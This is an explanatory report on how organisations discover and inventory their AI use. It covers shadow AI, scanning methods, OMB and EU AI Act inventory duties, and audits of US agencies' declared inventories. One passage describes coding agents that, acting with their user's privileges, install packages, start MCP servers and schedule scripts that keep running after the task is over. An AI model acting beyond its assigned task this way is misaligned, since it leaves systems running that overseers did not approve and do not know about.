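# Finding Where an Organisation Uses AI: Automated Discovery in Cloud, Code and Devices

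## Why organisations do not know where their AI runs

AI discovery means searching an organisation's cloud accounts, source code, installed programs and network traffic for signs of an AI model in use. The findings go into an inventory, a list of what the organisation uses AI for, who is responsible for each use and what technology is behind it. Most rules for governing AI are written as if this list exists, but many organisations have no list, or have one that covers only what staff have chosen to report. The people in charge can then be wrong about where their organisation uses AI.

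On 6 January 2026 Craig Guildford, then chief constable of West Midlands Police, the force for Birmingham and its surroundings, told MPs "We do not use AI". In October 2025 a local safety group had followed the force's advice and barred fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a football match at Aston Villa. The police evidence included an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham United that never took place. Guildford told the MPs that an officer had found this match by searching the web. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that he later withdrew his account, as the match had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. According to Steerpike, a column in *The Spectator*, Guildford said that others had told him the match came from a Google search and that his belief was "honestly held". The acting chief constable who replaced him stopped the force's use of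 Copilot, The JC reported.

Somebody in the force knew about the Copilot query, but the man who answered for the force in Parliament did not. An inventory entry for Copilot should have been enough to keep him from saying that the force used no AI, but he would have needed a record of the query itself to learn that Copilot had invented the match.

### Terms

Most rules govern the *AI use case*, which is one purpose for which an organisation uses AI, such as screening job applications. An *AI asset* is a technical item that a scanner can find, such as a model file, a library, an API key (the password a program uses to reach an online service) or an endpoint (the network address where a model answers requests). Use cases and assets do not match one to one. Screening job applications may depend on a key, an endpoint and two libraries, and a customer chatbot may use the same key.

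An *AI inventory* is a maintained list of an organisation's AI use cases, with the owner and assets for each. A *declared inventory* is one compiled by asking people and units to report their AI. *Discovery* uses technical evidence instead, and it finds assets. For example, a scanner can find an API key, but someone still has to work out that the key is used to screen applicants.

*Shadow AI* is AI used without the approval or knowledge of those responsible for governing it. The name comes from shadow IT, the older term for hardware and software that staff use without the IT department's approval. An approved assistant that nobody entered in the inventory is not shadow AI.

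Models reach an organisation in several ways. A cloud provider runs a *managed AI service*, such as Amazon Bedrock or Azure OpenAI, and customers call it through an API. A *self-hosted model* is one whose weights (the numbers that make up the model) are on machines the organisation controls. An *inherited model* comes with third-party software, without anyone in the organisation choosing it separately. An *AI bill of materials*, or AI-BOM, is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and libraries in a system.

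An *agent* is software in which a model chooses actions in a loop and tools carry them out, such as running commands, editing files or controlling a browser. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses a definition of this kind because it covers both a commercial coding assistant and a home-made script of a few dozen lines. Many agents get their tools from *MCP servers*. These are programs that offer tools or data through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP server on a laptop runs with the user's permissions.

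The last terms describe how well a scanner works. *Precision* is the share of its detections that are really AI. *Recall* is the share of the AI in the scanned systems that it detects. *Coverage* is the share of the organisation's systems that it can scan. Suppose a company has 1,000 systems and its scanner can scan 600 of them, which contain 120 AI assets. The scanner flags 100 items, of which 90 are AI. Coverage is 60%, precision 90% and recall 75%. If the other 400 systems hold 80 more AI assets, the company has found 90 out of 200, or 45%. Precision and recall don't reflect this gap because they measure only results from the scanned systems.

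### How AI arrives without a record

Organisations already keep records that ought to show new technology. The purchasing department logs contracts and payments. A software inventory lists the programs on company machines. In an architecture review, specialists examine the design of a system before it goes live. All of these depend on somebody buying, installing or proposing something, but an organisation can often start using AI without any of those steps.

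A team may add a language model to an application it already runs. If the application calls a managed service, the charge appears on an existing cloud provider's bill, so purchasing has no new supplier to notice. *'A scramble for visibility and control, as spend surges'* (Hale, 2026) reports that less than a third of organisations know what they spend on AI software. The software inventory does not change, because the team has installed no program. Reviewers looked at the application when it was new, and a few added lines of code may not prompt another review. Their findings can also go out of date because, as Canale and Soulis point out, most agents and developer kits let the user redirect requests by changing a single setting. An application that reviewers approved with one provider can then send its data to an aggregator, which resells many providers' models through one API.

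Self-hosting is another way AI use can go unnoticed. A team can download open weights for free and run them on a server that the company already lists under a description that does not mention AI.

Developers can install a coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex on a laptop without involving anyone else. If the tool is free or the developer pays for it personally, there is no purchase order. The software inventory picks up agents that come as ordinary desktop applications, but many agents run as extensions inside a code editor. In that case, the process on the machine is the editor, a legitimate program with a valid signature. An agent that the developer wrote has no installer, product name or signature. Architecture review does not help much because it covers systems that the company builds or runs, not personal tools on a laptop.

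A supplier may add an AI feature to software after the company has bought and reviewed it, or a marketing manager may switch one on. *Shadow AI is already inside your company* (Adebayo, 2026) notes that neither requires a procurement meeting or a lengthy security review. The purchasing records and software inventory still list the product, but under a name that predates the AI.

Staff can also connect an outside AI tool to a company account by clicking "Allow" on a consent screen. This uses OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise one service to act on their account at another without sharing the password. An employee of Vercel, a web hosting company, connected the AI tool Context.ai to a corporate Google account this way. SpecterOps' *The Vercel Breach Explains Why Identity Attack Path Management Can’t Wait* (2026) describes how attackers who had compromised Context.ai used the connection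 to get into Vercel's systems. Vercel confirmed the attack on 19 April 2026, according to the security company Trend Micro. Such a connection can be made without an invoice or installation. It appears in the identity system among the permissions that users have granted, which the usual records do not cover.

Inherited models are harder to see because the software that carries them may be well documented while the model itself is not. A developer who adds an open-source package for processing documents may also get a small model that reads scanned text. The package is free, so it does not go through purchasing. A software inventory that lists packages will record its name and version but not the model file inside, and some packages download that file only when they first run. Reviewers see only the components that the team chose, which do not include the model. Customers who buy a commercial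 product may not be able to look inside it at all, and depend on the supplier for an AI-BOM.

Agents themselves are the newest source of AI that an organisation does not know about. An agent acting with its user's privileges can install packages, start MCP servers, and write and schedule scripts, each of which may keep running after the original task is over. Nobody proposed or bought them. Canale and Soulis cite a 2026 McKinsey survey in which almost one in three respondents reported that their organisation had passed up a software purchase because it could build the product itself with coding agents. Software built this way leaves no purchase record, and it may be a script with no installer for the software inventory to register. It can start as one person's shortcut and be handling real data before anyone thinks it needs a review. *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet*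 (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey of 151 healthcare leaders in which 70% had found an AI-built tool handling patient data without the IT department's knowledge.

Software written by AI does not always use AI. A generated script that renames files contains no model, so a scanner for AI has no reason to flag it. If the script instead sends each incoming email to a model for sorting, it is an AI asset that serves a use case. Some of the tools agents leave behind can create more tools. Canale and Soulis model how unapproved tools could multiply this way, though they know of no measurement of the rate. Agents also bring their own accounts and credentials, which IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* describes as difficult to inventory.

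### What people report

Much of the evidence on unrecorded AI comes from asking people about it. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The questions about work went to the 32,352 who had jobs. The University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG paid for the study, and the university's researchers ran it independently. Among employees who use AI at work, 44% said they had used it in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61% said they had avoided revealing that they used it. Both figures count every answer other than "never". Excluding "rarely" lowers them to 31% and 42%.

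These figures can include tools that the IT department knows about, so they do not measure unlisted AI, although people often use them that way. An employee may break the policy by pasting customer data into an approved assistant, or hide from a colleague that a licensed product drafted a memo. The answers about access are more useful for an inventory. Of the respondents, 70% said they use free public tools for work and 42% said they use tools from their employer (they could pick both). And 56% had used an AI tool at work without knowing whether the rules allowed it. The survey was anonymous, but Gillespie and colleagues think it may still understate improper use, since people tend to present themselves well.

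An organisation that leaves generative AI off its inventory because it has banned it is probably making a mistake. Breaches of policy were most common among employees who said their organisation had banned generative AI, at 67%, compared with 33% where there was no policy. Part of that gap is due to the question itself, because nobody can breach a policy that does not exist.

IBM's yearly *Cost of a Data Breach* study puts its questions to organisations, and only to ones that have suffered a breach. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carried out the 2026 edition with 602 organisations whose breaches fell between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM (2026) sponsored and analysed the work, and it sells security products of the kind that the findings favour. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* sets out the results on shadow AI:

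| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Security incidents involving shadow AI | 20% | 43% |
| Average cost of a breach involving shadow AI | $4.63 million | $5.39 million |
| AI policy in place | 37% | 32% |
| Regular audits for unsanctioned AI | 34% | 29% |

The rise from 20% to 43% is weaker evidence of growth than it looks. Ponemon draws a different sample each year, chooses organisations by judgement rather than at random, and relies on what they report about themselves. The wording also differs. IBM (2025) described the earlier 20% as organisations with a breach "due to shadow AI", which is narrower than an incident that involved shadow AI. Better detection would also raise the figure, because organisations can report only the shadow AI they have found, although the fall in audits counts against that explanation.

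The often repeated claim that shadow AI adds $670,000 to the cost of a breach also comes from the 2025 edition. IBM compared average breach costs at organisations with a lot of shadow AI and at those with little or none. The two groups may differ in other ways, so the comparison does not show that shadow AI caused the extra cost.

### What scanners count

Measurements of systems do not depend on what people are willing to admit, but so far they come mostly from companies that sell discovery tools. Adebayo reports that one of these companies, Reco, found that 80% of the AI tools in its data operated without IT oversight, and that small and medium-sized companies averaged 414 unsanctioned AI tools per 1,000 employees. These figures count tools, so they cannot confirm or refute a survey that counts people. A few enthusiasts who try many tools could account for a large part of the 80%.

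Canale and Soulis cite another vendor, which examined nearly 10,000 developer environments. It found at least one MCP server in 50.8% of them and two or more AI coding environments in 43%. In a study of its own discovery customers, the same vendor reported that security teams can see roughly a third of their organisation's real AI footprint. Companies that buy a discovery tool may well already suspect a problem, so the figure may not hold elsewhere. Nobody has an independent count of the "real" footprint to check it against. If the vendor's total comes from its own scans, AI that both the scanner and the security team missed would make the true share lower than a third, and false detections would make it higher.

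## Deciding what the inventory must contain

A company has to decide what counts as AI and what counts as one item before it can say what share of its AI it has found. One person might list 40 items by counting the purposes the company uses AI for, while another lists 4,000 by counting every key, model file and library. The rules that apply to the company partly determine what it must count.

### Rules that demand a list

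US federal agencies have the most detailed duty. Congress created it in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend and operate, sets the rules for carrying it out. OMB issued the current rules in 2025 under the title *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum usually known by its number, M-25-21. Each agency must inventory its AI use cases at least once a year, send the inventory to OMB and publish a version of it. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as the "specific scenario" in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI to advance its mission, improve its decisions or benefit the public. An agency that is unsure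 whether to report something should report it.

Heavier duties apply to *high-impact* uses, where the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A use can be high-impact even if a human reviews every decision. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to introduce minimum practices for these uses, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment and a way for people to appeal. They must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer has granted a waiver.

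Companies that follow the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2023, also need a list. The framework's item GOVERN 1.6 calls for mechanisms to inventory AI systems, resourced according to the organisation's risk priorities. Bank supervisors are stricter, and their demands predate the current interest in AI. Since May 2024, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has expected banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements to keep a comprehensive inventory of all their models, under its supervisory statement SS1/23. The statement's definition of a model covers almost any quantitative method that turns input data into output, including AI.

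### Rules that only assume one

The EU's AI Act has no general duty to keep an inventory. Most of its obligations fall on *providers*, who develop an AI system and put it on the market or into service under their own name. *Deployers*, who use a system in their work, have fewer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell employees before using it on them at work. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. A company can do all this without a formal inventory, but it has to know which high-risk systems it uses.

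In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026, a date many compliance guides still give. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III of the Act, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) summarises as including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. For AI in products that already have EU safety rules, they begin on 2 August 2028. The duties do not apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date unless its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Deployers therefore need to know when a product first came onto the EU market and whether its design has changed since.

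The Act does create one list, a database kept by the EU. According to the European Commission's *Article 49* page, providers must register Annex III systems there before putting them on the market or into service, and public bodies must register each such system they use. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead. A private deployer does not have to register, though a recital of the Act says it may. But a private company that builds its own tool can become a provider. For example, an employer that writes a program to rank job applicants and uses it under its own name would have to register it, even if the program began as one recruiter's experiment with a coding agent.

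Providers must also register Annex III systems that they have judged not to be high-risk. The Commission proposed dropping this requirement in November 2025, but the final Omnibus kept it and shortened the registration form. Guides based on the proposal are therefore wrong on this point.

The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk AI, but registration is in Section 5, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists it as in force since 2 August 2026. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Section 1, so they do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* page shows that a public body's entry must also include a summary of a fundamental rights impact assessment, which nobody has to carry out yet. It is therefore unclear what a public body could be penalised for failing to register before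 the classification rules apply.

ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard for managing AI, also does not require a single inventory. To be certified, an organisation must assess the risks and impacts of its AI systems and document the data, tools, computing and people they depend on. The organisation chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, so it may have no list of AI systems for the rest.

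### Purposes and assets

OMB counts use cases, the EU and NIST count systems, and the PRA counts models. The EU's unit is closer to OMB's than the word "system" suggests, because a system falls under Annex III based on its intended purpose. Scanners count assets, so an inventory has to connect assets to purposes.

Suppose a company pays for one language model on Amazon Bedrock. Customer service uses it to draft replies, the accounts department to sort invoices, and the personnel department to rank job applicants. A scan of the cloud account finds one model, but the company has three use cases, and only the ranking of applicants is likely to be high-risk in the EU. That use case depends on four assets: the Bedrock model, an API key in the recruitment application, a small model, stored as a file, that scores how well a CV fits a job advert, and an open-source library that extracts text from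 PDFs.

If the company lists only assets, it has to choose a single risk rating for the Bedrock model. A rating that suits invoices leaves the hiring use without an assessment, while one that suits hiring obliges the accounts department to assess how sorting invoices affects fundamental rights. If the company lists only use cases, it can't look up which ones are affected when someone finds a flaw in the PDF library or the supplier withdraws the model. It needs both lists, with a link between each use case and every asset it relies on. This example has three use cases, four assets and six links.

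The company still has to decide how finely to divide its purposes. "Recruitment" is too broad if one tool writes job adverts and another rejects candidates, but one entry per job advert would be too narrow. OMB allows agencies to streamline approvals for uses that are closely related in context and have substantially similar risks, and the same test works for an inventory. Two uses can share an entry if they have the same owner, affect the same people and would get the same risk rating.

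### A minimal record

OMB's form for the 2025 inventory has 32 fields, nine of them only for deployed high-impact uses. None asks for the name or version of the model. The closest are the supplier's name and the name of the IT system that the agency has authorised, so an agency could complete the whole form and still be unable to find every use that depends on a particular model. The EU's entry for a public body has only five items, one of which is a link to the provider's own entry. Neither form was meant for day-to-day management. A record that serves both the rules and the people who run the systems can be fairly short:

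| Field | Content | Who can fill it |
|---|---|---|
| Name and number | A plain description and a permanent identifier | A person writes the name; software assigns the number |
| Purpose | The task, and what happens to the output | A person |
| Owner | Someone who can change or stop the use | A person; a scanner can suggest the account holder or the author of the code |
| People affected | Whose rights, money, work or safety the output can touch | A person |
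| Risk rating | The rating under each rule that applies, with the reason and date | A person |
| Supplier and role | Who made the system, and whether the organisation is its provider or deployer | A scanner can often identify the supplier; a person decides the role |
| Status and dates | Planned, pilot, in use or retired; first use; major changes | A scanner gives the dates it first and last saw the assets; a person gives the status |
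| Data | The data that goes in, and whether it is personal | A scanner can find connected databases; a person confirms what the system uses |
| Assets | Models and versions, endpoints, keys, libraries, devices | A scanner, where it has access |
| Evidence | Where each asset turned up, by what method, and when last confirmed | A scanner |
| Assessments | Links to approvals, impact assessments and waivers | A person |

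The entry for a key should hold an identifier, never the key itself, or the inventory becomes a place to steal credentials from.

The fields a scanner can fill in, such as model versions and the date of last use, go out of date fastest, and people are bad at keeping them current. The legal duties, however, depend mostly on fields that a person must fill in. Software can guess a system's purpose from a repository's name or a prompt's text, which may save the owner some typing. But a prompt that tells a model to score a CV from 1 to 10 doesn't show whether a recruiter reads the low scores or the system rejects those applicants automatically.

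A new inventory will list some assets with no known purpose and some use cases with no assets. The purpose of an asset is a question for whoever controls it. Use cases lack assets when they are still plans or when they run where the scanner cannot reach. Matching assets to use cases is a separate task, and it is better to leave a field visibly blank than to fill it with a guess.

### Where to draw the line

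The first difficulty is deciding whether older statistical models count as AI. OMB excludes systems that follow only rules written by people, but it warns that having few parameters or learning from little data does not make a system too simple to count. A credit score is therefore AI if its weights came from fitting a regression to past loans, but not if a committee chose them, even if the formula is the same. The EU's AI Act instead covers systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs, and the Commission's guidelines of February 2025 exclude some simple prediction methods, such as forecasting from a historical average. Agencies have found such distinctions hard to apply. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, mentions two inventories with uses that the agencies later decided were not AI. A sensible policy is to list any model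 that was fitted to data and influences decisions about people, and to note which legal definitions it meets. A bank can link to its existing model inventory.

AI features in office software raise the opposite problem, because there are many of them and most are harmless. The Advancing American AI Act excludes common commercial products with AI inside them from its definition of an AI system, giving word processors and map navigation as examples. OMB nevertheless has agencies report AI tools in word processors and AI route planning. These are among 20 common uses, along with transcribing meetings, drafting documents and generating code, that an agency can report once however many offices have them. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), which covers the central bank's own use of AI, follows this scheme, with one file for individual uses and another for consolidated uses.

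Other organisations can copy the two tiers, but they should also copy OMB's exception for high-impact uses, which always need their own entries. West Midlands Police got its invented football match from Copilot, an office assistant. Asking an assistant for background facts looks like one of the 20 common uses until the answer goes into the evidence for barring fans from a stadium. Staff need to notice when a use changes in this way, so the collective entry should list the kinds of decision that require a separate entry.

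Pilots belong in the inventory. OMB requires agencies to list AI uses in development and testing as well as those in full operation. It lets small, short pilots skip the minimum practices for high-impact AI if the chief AI officer certifies each pilot and the agency tracks the certificates centrally. Exempt pilots therefore need a record too, and including an end date makes it harder for a pilot to become permanent without a decision.

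OMB asks agencies to list a retired use once more, in the following year's inventory. After that, the agency can drop the entry but must not reuse its number. OMB counts a use as retired only if it was in the previous inventory, so a system that an agency starts in February and abandons in October may never be listed. An organisation should keep retired entries in its own inventory for longer, because a rejected applicant may complain a year after the tool has gone. Marking a system as retired also does not switch it off, but a scanner can check whether the old key still works.

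Personal accounts are easy to leave out of the inventory because the organisation neither pays for nor controls them, but the Melbourne survey found that free public tools were more common at work than tools provided by employers. OMB defines a use case by what the AI is for, regardless of who holds the account. EU law defines a deployer as someone who uses a system "under its authority", and it is debatable whether that describes an employer whose staff use a tool without its knowledge. The inventory can record the work purpose, the product and the kind of data involved without naming employees. That is usually enough to decide whether to provide an approved alternative, and staff are more likely to answer honestly if they are not identified.

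### Does governance have to wait for discovery?

An organisation can't govern an AI system it doesn't know about, but that doesn't mean it must finish searching before it starts governing, or that the search has to be technical. If a manager reports a hiring tool in an email, the organisation can assess that tool as well as if a scanner had found it. Vendors often present discovery as the step that must come before all others, and there is research behind the idea. Canale and Soulis call detection a precondition of governance, "though not a sufficient one". They cite a study of 27 shadow systems that organisations phased out, replaced or kept under proper management, all of which required finding the systems first.

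Some duties require an inventory entry for each system. Risk classification is a judgement about a particular use of AI, and an impact assessment under M-25-21 has to describe that use's intended purpose, the quality of the data and the possible effects on the public. But each assessment needs only its own entry, so an agency that knows of one high-impact system can start assessing it before the rest of the inventory is complete.

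Incident response depends much more on the list being complete. When a supplier announces that attackers have compromised a model or a library, the organisation has to find every use of it quickly. An incomplete inventory will produce a partial answer that looks complete. The search starts from assets, so a list of purposes alone is of little help.

Other measures can start without a list. A purchasing department can require suppliers to disclose AI features in every new contract and forbid them to train on the customer's data. This will miss everything that arrives without a purchase, but it slows the growth of the backlog and adds an entry to the inventory with each contract. Staff training can also begin at once. The AI Act has required it in some form since February 2025. Since the Omnibus, providers and deployers must "support the development" of their staff's AI literacy but need not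 guarantee any particular level. Knowing which tools staff use would improve the training, since the Act also requires employers to consider the context of use.

The Act's prohibitions also apply to a company without an inventory, whether or not it knows that it is breaking them. The Omnibus added a prohibition, from 2 December 2026, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. But a company can't tell from a ban alone whether anyone obeys it. Canale and Soulis cite a modelling study of staff who bring their own AI to work, in which prohibition left the risk close to its level with no special measures.

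A more modest position is that a list of the high-risk uses is enough. The law gives this considerable support. The AI Act's main deployer duties and OMB's minimum practices cover only the riskier uses, and OMB considers it "impracticable" to report every instance of AI in commercial software individually. An organisation can also start such a list from decisions it already knows it makes, such as an employer's hiring, promotions and dismissals or a council's allocation of housing and benefits, rather than from a search for AI. By asking what software contributes to those decisions, it can have a usable list within weeks.

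The list must also include uses that fall in a high-risk category but are judged not to be high-risk. OMB presumes that certain categories are high-impact, and an official who decides that a use in one of them is not must put the reasons in writing. EU providers must likewise document and register the Annex III systems they have judged not to be high-risk. Building the list by going through decisions also misses tools that individuals have brought in themselves, unless they mention them, and harm unrelated to decisions. The attackers who reached Vercel came in through an employee's connection to an outside AI tool, which would have had no obvious place on a list of decisions about people.

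For a private company in the EU that uses AI but builds none, a list based on decisions is probably the best preparation for December 2027, and waiting for a full scan would waste time. But such a list cannot show that AI is absent. A chief constable with a perfect record of his force's high-risk systems would still have had no basis for telling Parliament "We do not use AI". He would also have needed to know where people had looked, what methods they had used, and how much those methods usually miss.

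## Asking people first, and what that misses

Most organisations begin an inventory by asking staff in every unit to fill in a form, then collecting the answers in a list. This is cheap, needs no access to systems and brings in facts that scanners can't find. US federal agencies have made their inventories this way for several years, and auditors have checked some of them, so there is good evidence of where the method fails.

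### Making a declared inventory

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, has a detailed process, which GAO described in a March 2026 audit. Every AI use case has an owner, a leader in the responsible business unit. The owner must submit a form as soon as managers approve resources for the project, document the model and its data before the system goes into operation, and check the entry at least once a year. A central governance team writes instructions for each field and sends agency-wide calls for entries, most recently in October 2024 and August 2025.

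A form works only if the person filling it in knows that a system contains AI. Interviewers can avoid this problem by asking about the work instead. An official who would answer "no" to a question about AI may still be able to say which software ranks the cases and what happens to those at the bottom. But interviews take time. The IRS team used to review entries by meeting their owners, but suspended these reviews in early 2025 after losing more than three-quarters of its staff.

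Purchasing records offer a check on what people report. About 80% of the IRS's AI use cases in June 2025 involved some contracting. The procurement office had run some keyword searches using terms from OMB's guidance, but it had not reviewed all its existing contracts for AI, and thousands of documents remained unexamined. Officials told GAO that keyword searches have limits because contracts describe the result the agency wants, often without mentioning the technology. Contract titles can omit it too. In January 2026 the Small Business Administration (SBA) signed a $300,000 deal with the data company Palantir, which was listed in contracting documents as "SBA Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp", according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). A search of titles for "artificial intelligence" would miss this contract even if the work involved AI.

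An IRS official who had tested keyword searches still thought they were feasible. GAO suggested that the procurement and governance teams choose the keywords together and examine the most likely results. With new contracts it is easier to ask the vendor, and OMB has told agencies to require vendors to disclose their use of AI where appropriate.

The last step is for the head of each unit to sign its list, even if the list is empty. OMB similarly requires an agency that uses no AI to notify OMB by email and post a statement on its website. A signed "none" is better than no reply because it shows that somebody received the question. It is more useful if the unit head also records whom they asked and when.

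### What only people can report

Purpose is one of the fields a person has to fill in, and one of the IRS's models shows why. The agency first developed the model to select tax returns for research audits, but two other business units now use it to select returns that look non-compliant. A scan could find the model but miss the difference between these uses, which matters to a taxpayer who is being audited.

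The IRS put all three uses in one entry, but GAO thought they should be separate. IRS officials disagreed because the uses have a similar goal. GAO has the better case, since the uses belong to different units and affect different groups of taxpayers, so their risks may differ. The two agencies could debate this only because somebody had written down what each unit did with the model.

People can also report AI before it is fully deployed. Of the IRS's 126 active use cases in June 2025, 77 were still in development. Across the government, Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that nearly 60% of the 2025 entries with information on deployment were pilots or at an earlier stage. A scanner may find nothing at these stages, when a project is easiest to change.

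Declarations can also list several purposes for one product, though the detail may be misleading. The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) has no individual use cases, only 11 common commercial uses. Nine of them, including sorting email, drafting documents and generating code, rely on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Every row gives the same range of 1 to 100 licences or users. A reader can't tell whether staff use Copilot for all nine purposes or whether somebody ticked everything it can do. Usage logs might settle that, if they record which features people use.

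### The federal count

GAO's December 2023 audit covered 23 agencies. Twenty reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI for the 2022 fiscal year, and three reported none. Only five of the 20 gave comprehensive information on every use, while the other 15 had gaps or errors. Two agencies, the Departments of Homeland Security and State, listed things they later decided were not AI, according to Global Government Forum's *US agencies lack ‘comprehensive and accurate’ AI inventories, GAO report finds*. It also reports eight duplicate entries, and 151 whose stage of development did not fit the template.

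Even the total varied by source. FedScoop noted that the government's consolidated spreadsheet listed just over 700 AI uses, whereas GAO counted about 888 that agencies had made public.

"Comprehensive" in this audit refers to the information in the entries. An agency could complete every field for ten uses, leave out another ten and still be among the five. The audit is therefore good evidence that agencies filled in the forms badly, but it can't show what share of their AI they listed.

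The inventory for 2025, which OMB published in April 2026, is much larger. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* gives 3,611 use cases from 56 agencies. Brookings counts 41 agencies with individual use cases. The other 15 may have reported no AI at all or, like the trade commission, only common commercial products.

Government Executive reports that the number of disclosed federal AI uses grew by 105%, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports nearly 70%. They agree on the 2025 total but start from different totals for 2024. Government Executive starts from 1,757, which appears to be an early count. Martorana (2025), then the government's chief information officer, reported more than 1,700 uses at 37 agencies in *AI in Action* on 15 January 2025. OMB processed updates as they came in, and by 23 January its *2024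 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* showed 2,133 uses at 41 agencies. This later count is a better baseline because it is more complete, and growth from it is 69%.

Even 69% overstates the growth in actual use. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the increase did not reflect a major change in its use of AI. The agency had started to include research and development projects that it had not reported before. Without NASA, the total rises from 2,115 to 3,186, or 51%. GAO reported in July 2025 that a clarified definition of research and development had lowered the 2024 counts at NASA and the Department of Energy. Energy's count then rose from 79 to 340 in the 2025 inventory.

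The remaining growth is probably a mixture of new uses and better reporting. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop, "It's probably both and also NASA." The two are hard to separate because some agencies do not keep the permanent identifiers that OMB requires. Brookings instead matched entries by agency and name, and could link just over 1,000 uses across the two years. The other 2024 entries may describe systems that agencies have since retired or renamed.

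### Two agencies up close

The SBA published no AI inventory for any year from 2021 to 2024. It published its first on 12 March 2026, six weeks after the deadline for the 2025 inventory. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* says that officials believed the agency had nothing to report for 2021 to 2023, although in 2021 it had adopted a machine-learning system to prevent fraud in pandemic loans. They had looked for AI only in the office of the chief information officer.

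In 2024 the SBA introduced a central form for the whole agency and compiled an internal list of 21 AI uses, but never published the list. Officials could not explain why, because the staff responsible had left and nobody had documented the decisions.

The March 2026 inventory also gave 2025 operational dates for seven use cases that, officials told GAO, were still in early development and had no end users. In September 2026, the SBA's inspector general reported that the inventory had left out a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact. FedScoop reports that SBA managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. By the time the agency agreed to set up a process for collecting all its AI use cases, it had left two separate tools for finding fraud in pandemic loans out of its public reporting.

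The IRS is a better test of the method because it had a form, a policy and a team in charge. GAO found 126 active use cases in the IRS's internal inventory of June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. The public version leaves out 65 of the 126, more than half, because they were too sensitive or were exempt research.

GAO found at least one fault in 62 entries. More than a quarter of the use cases had no stated benefit, nearly 10% lacked a status or a stage of development, and at least 10% did not name all the business units involved. After the staff cuts, the governance team had begun to accept entries with only a name, a unit and points of contact. Officials said they preferred a partial entry to none. That is sensible for a short-staffed team, because it can fill in missing details later only if it knows the system exists.

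The inventory entirely omitted the AI that ID.me, an outside company, uses to verify taxpayers' identities, including its biometric technology. It also lacked several tools that the Criminal Investigation unit uses to gather online information for building cases. GAO found these omissions by reading documents and interviewing officials, so there may be others that only a technical search would reveal.

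### Why the lists go wrong

The SBA's first mistake was to ask too few people. A scan might have found the early fraud tool, but only if it covered the loan programmes' systems. An IT office that overlooks those programmes when sending out a form may also overlook them when scanning. The obvious remedy was to send the form to every unit, but that still misses AI that belongs to nobody on the mailing list. Brookings notes that the federal inventories do not account for AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body the Trump administration launched in 2025.

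Unclear definitions affect both what people list and how they count it. The 2023 federal guidance told agencies to include all regression models, however simple, but the 2024 guidance did not. IRS officials called the definition of AI a moving target. The agency's criminal investigators said the 2024 requirements were unclear about commercial tools, and they planned to submit seven more use cases under the clearer rules for 2025.

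A scanner could apply the same rule to every system each year, so its count of NASA's models would not jump from 18 to 425 because of new reporting guidance. But the scanner's maker would choose the rule, and it may not match the legal definition. A scanner also cannot reliably tell basic research, which is generally exempt, from research meant to produce a tool for the agency. People have to decide such cases, and the inventory should record their reasons so that next year's team does not have to start again.

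Owners also have little incentive to report. An entry means more paperwork, and a high-impact label brings testing, assessments and the risk of having to stop using the AI. FedScoop found that several agencies changed their inventories around the April 2026 compliance deadline, in some cases removing the label. Brookings identified 32 uses that agencies had flagged in 2024 as affecting rights or safety but did not call high-impact in 2025. Nine were law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. For more than half of the 32, the agency said the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision.

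This does not prove that agencies were avoiding the rules, because the criteria had changed and 85% of the flagged uses that Brookings could match kept a high-impact label. But Brookings found that agencies had left out some of the required details on managing risk for more than 85% of the deployed uses they labelled high-impact.

Scanning partly addresses the incentive problem because it can find an unreported system without the owner's cooperation, and owners who know this may be more willing to report. But it can't show whether an official relies on a model's score or merely glances at it, and the high-impact label depends on this.

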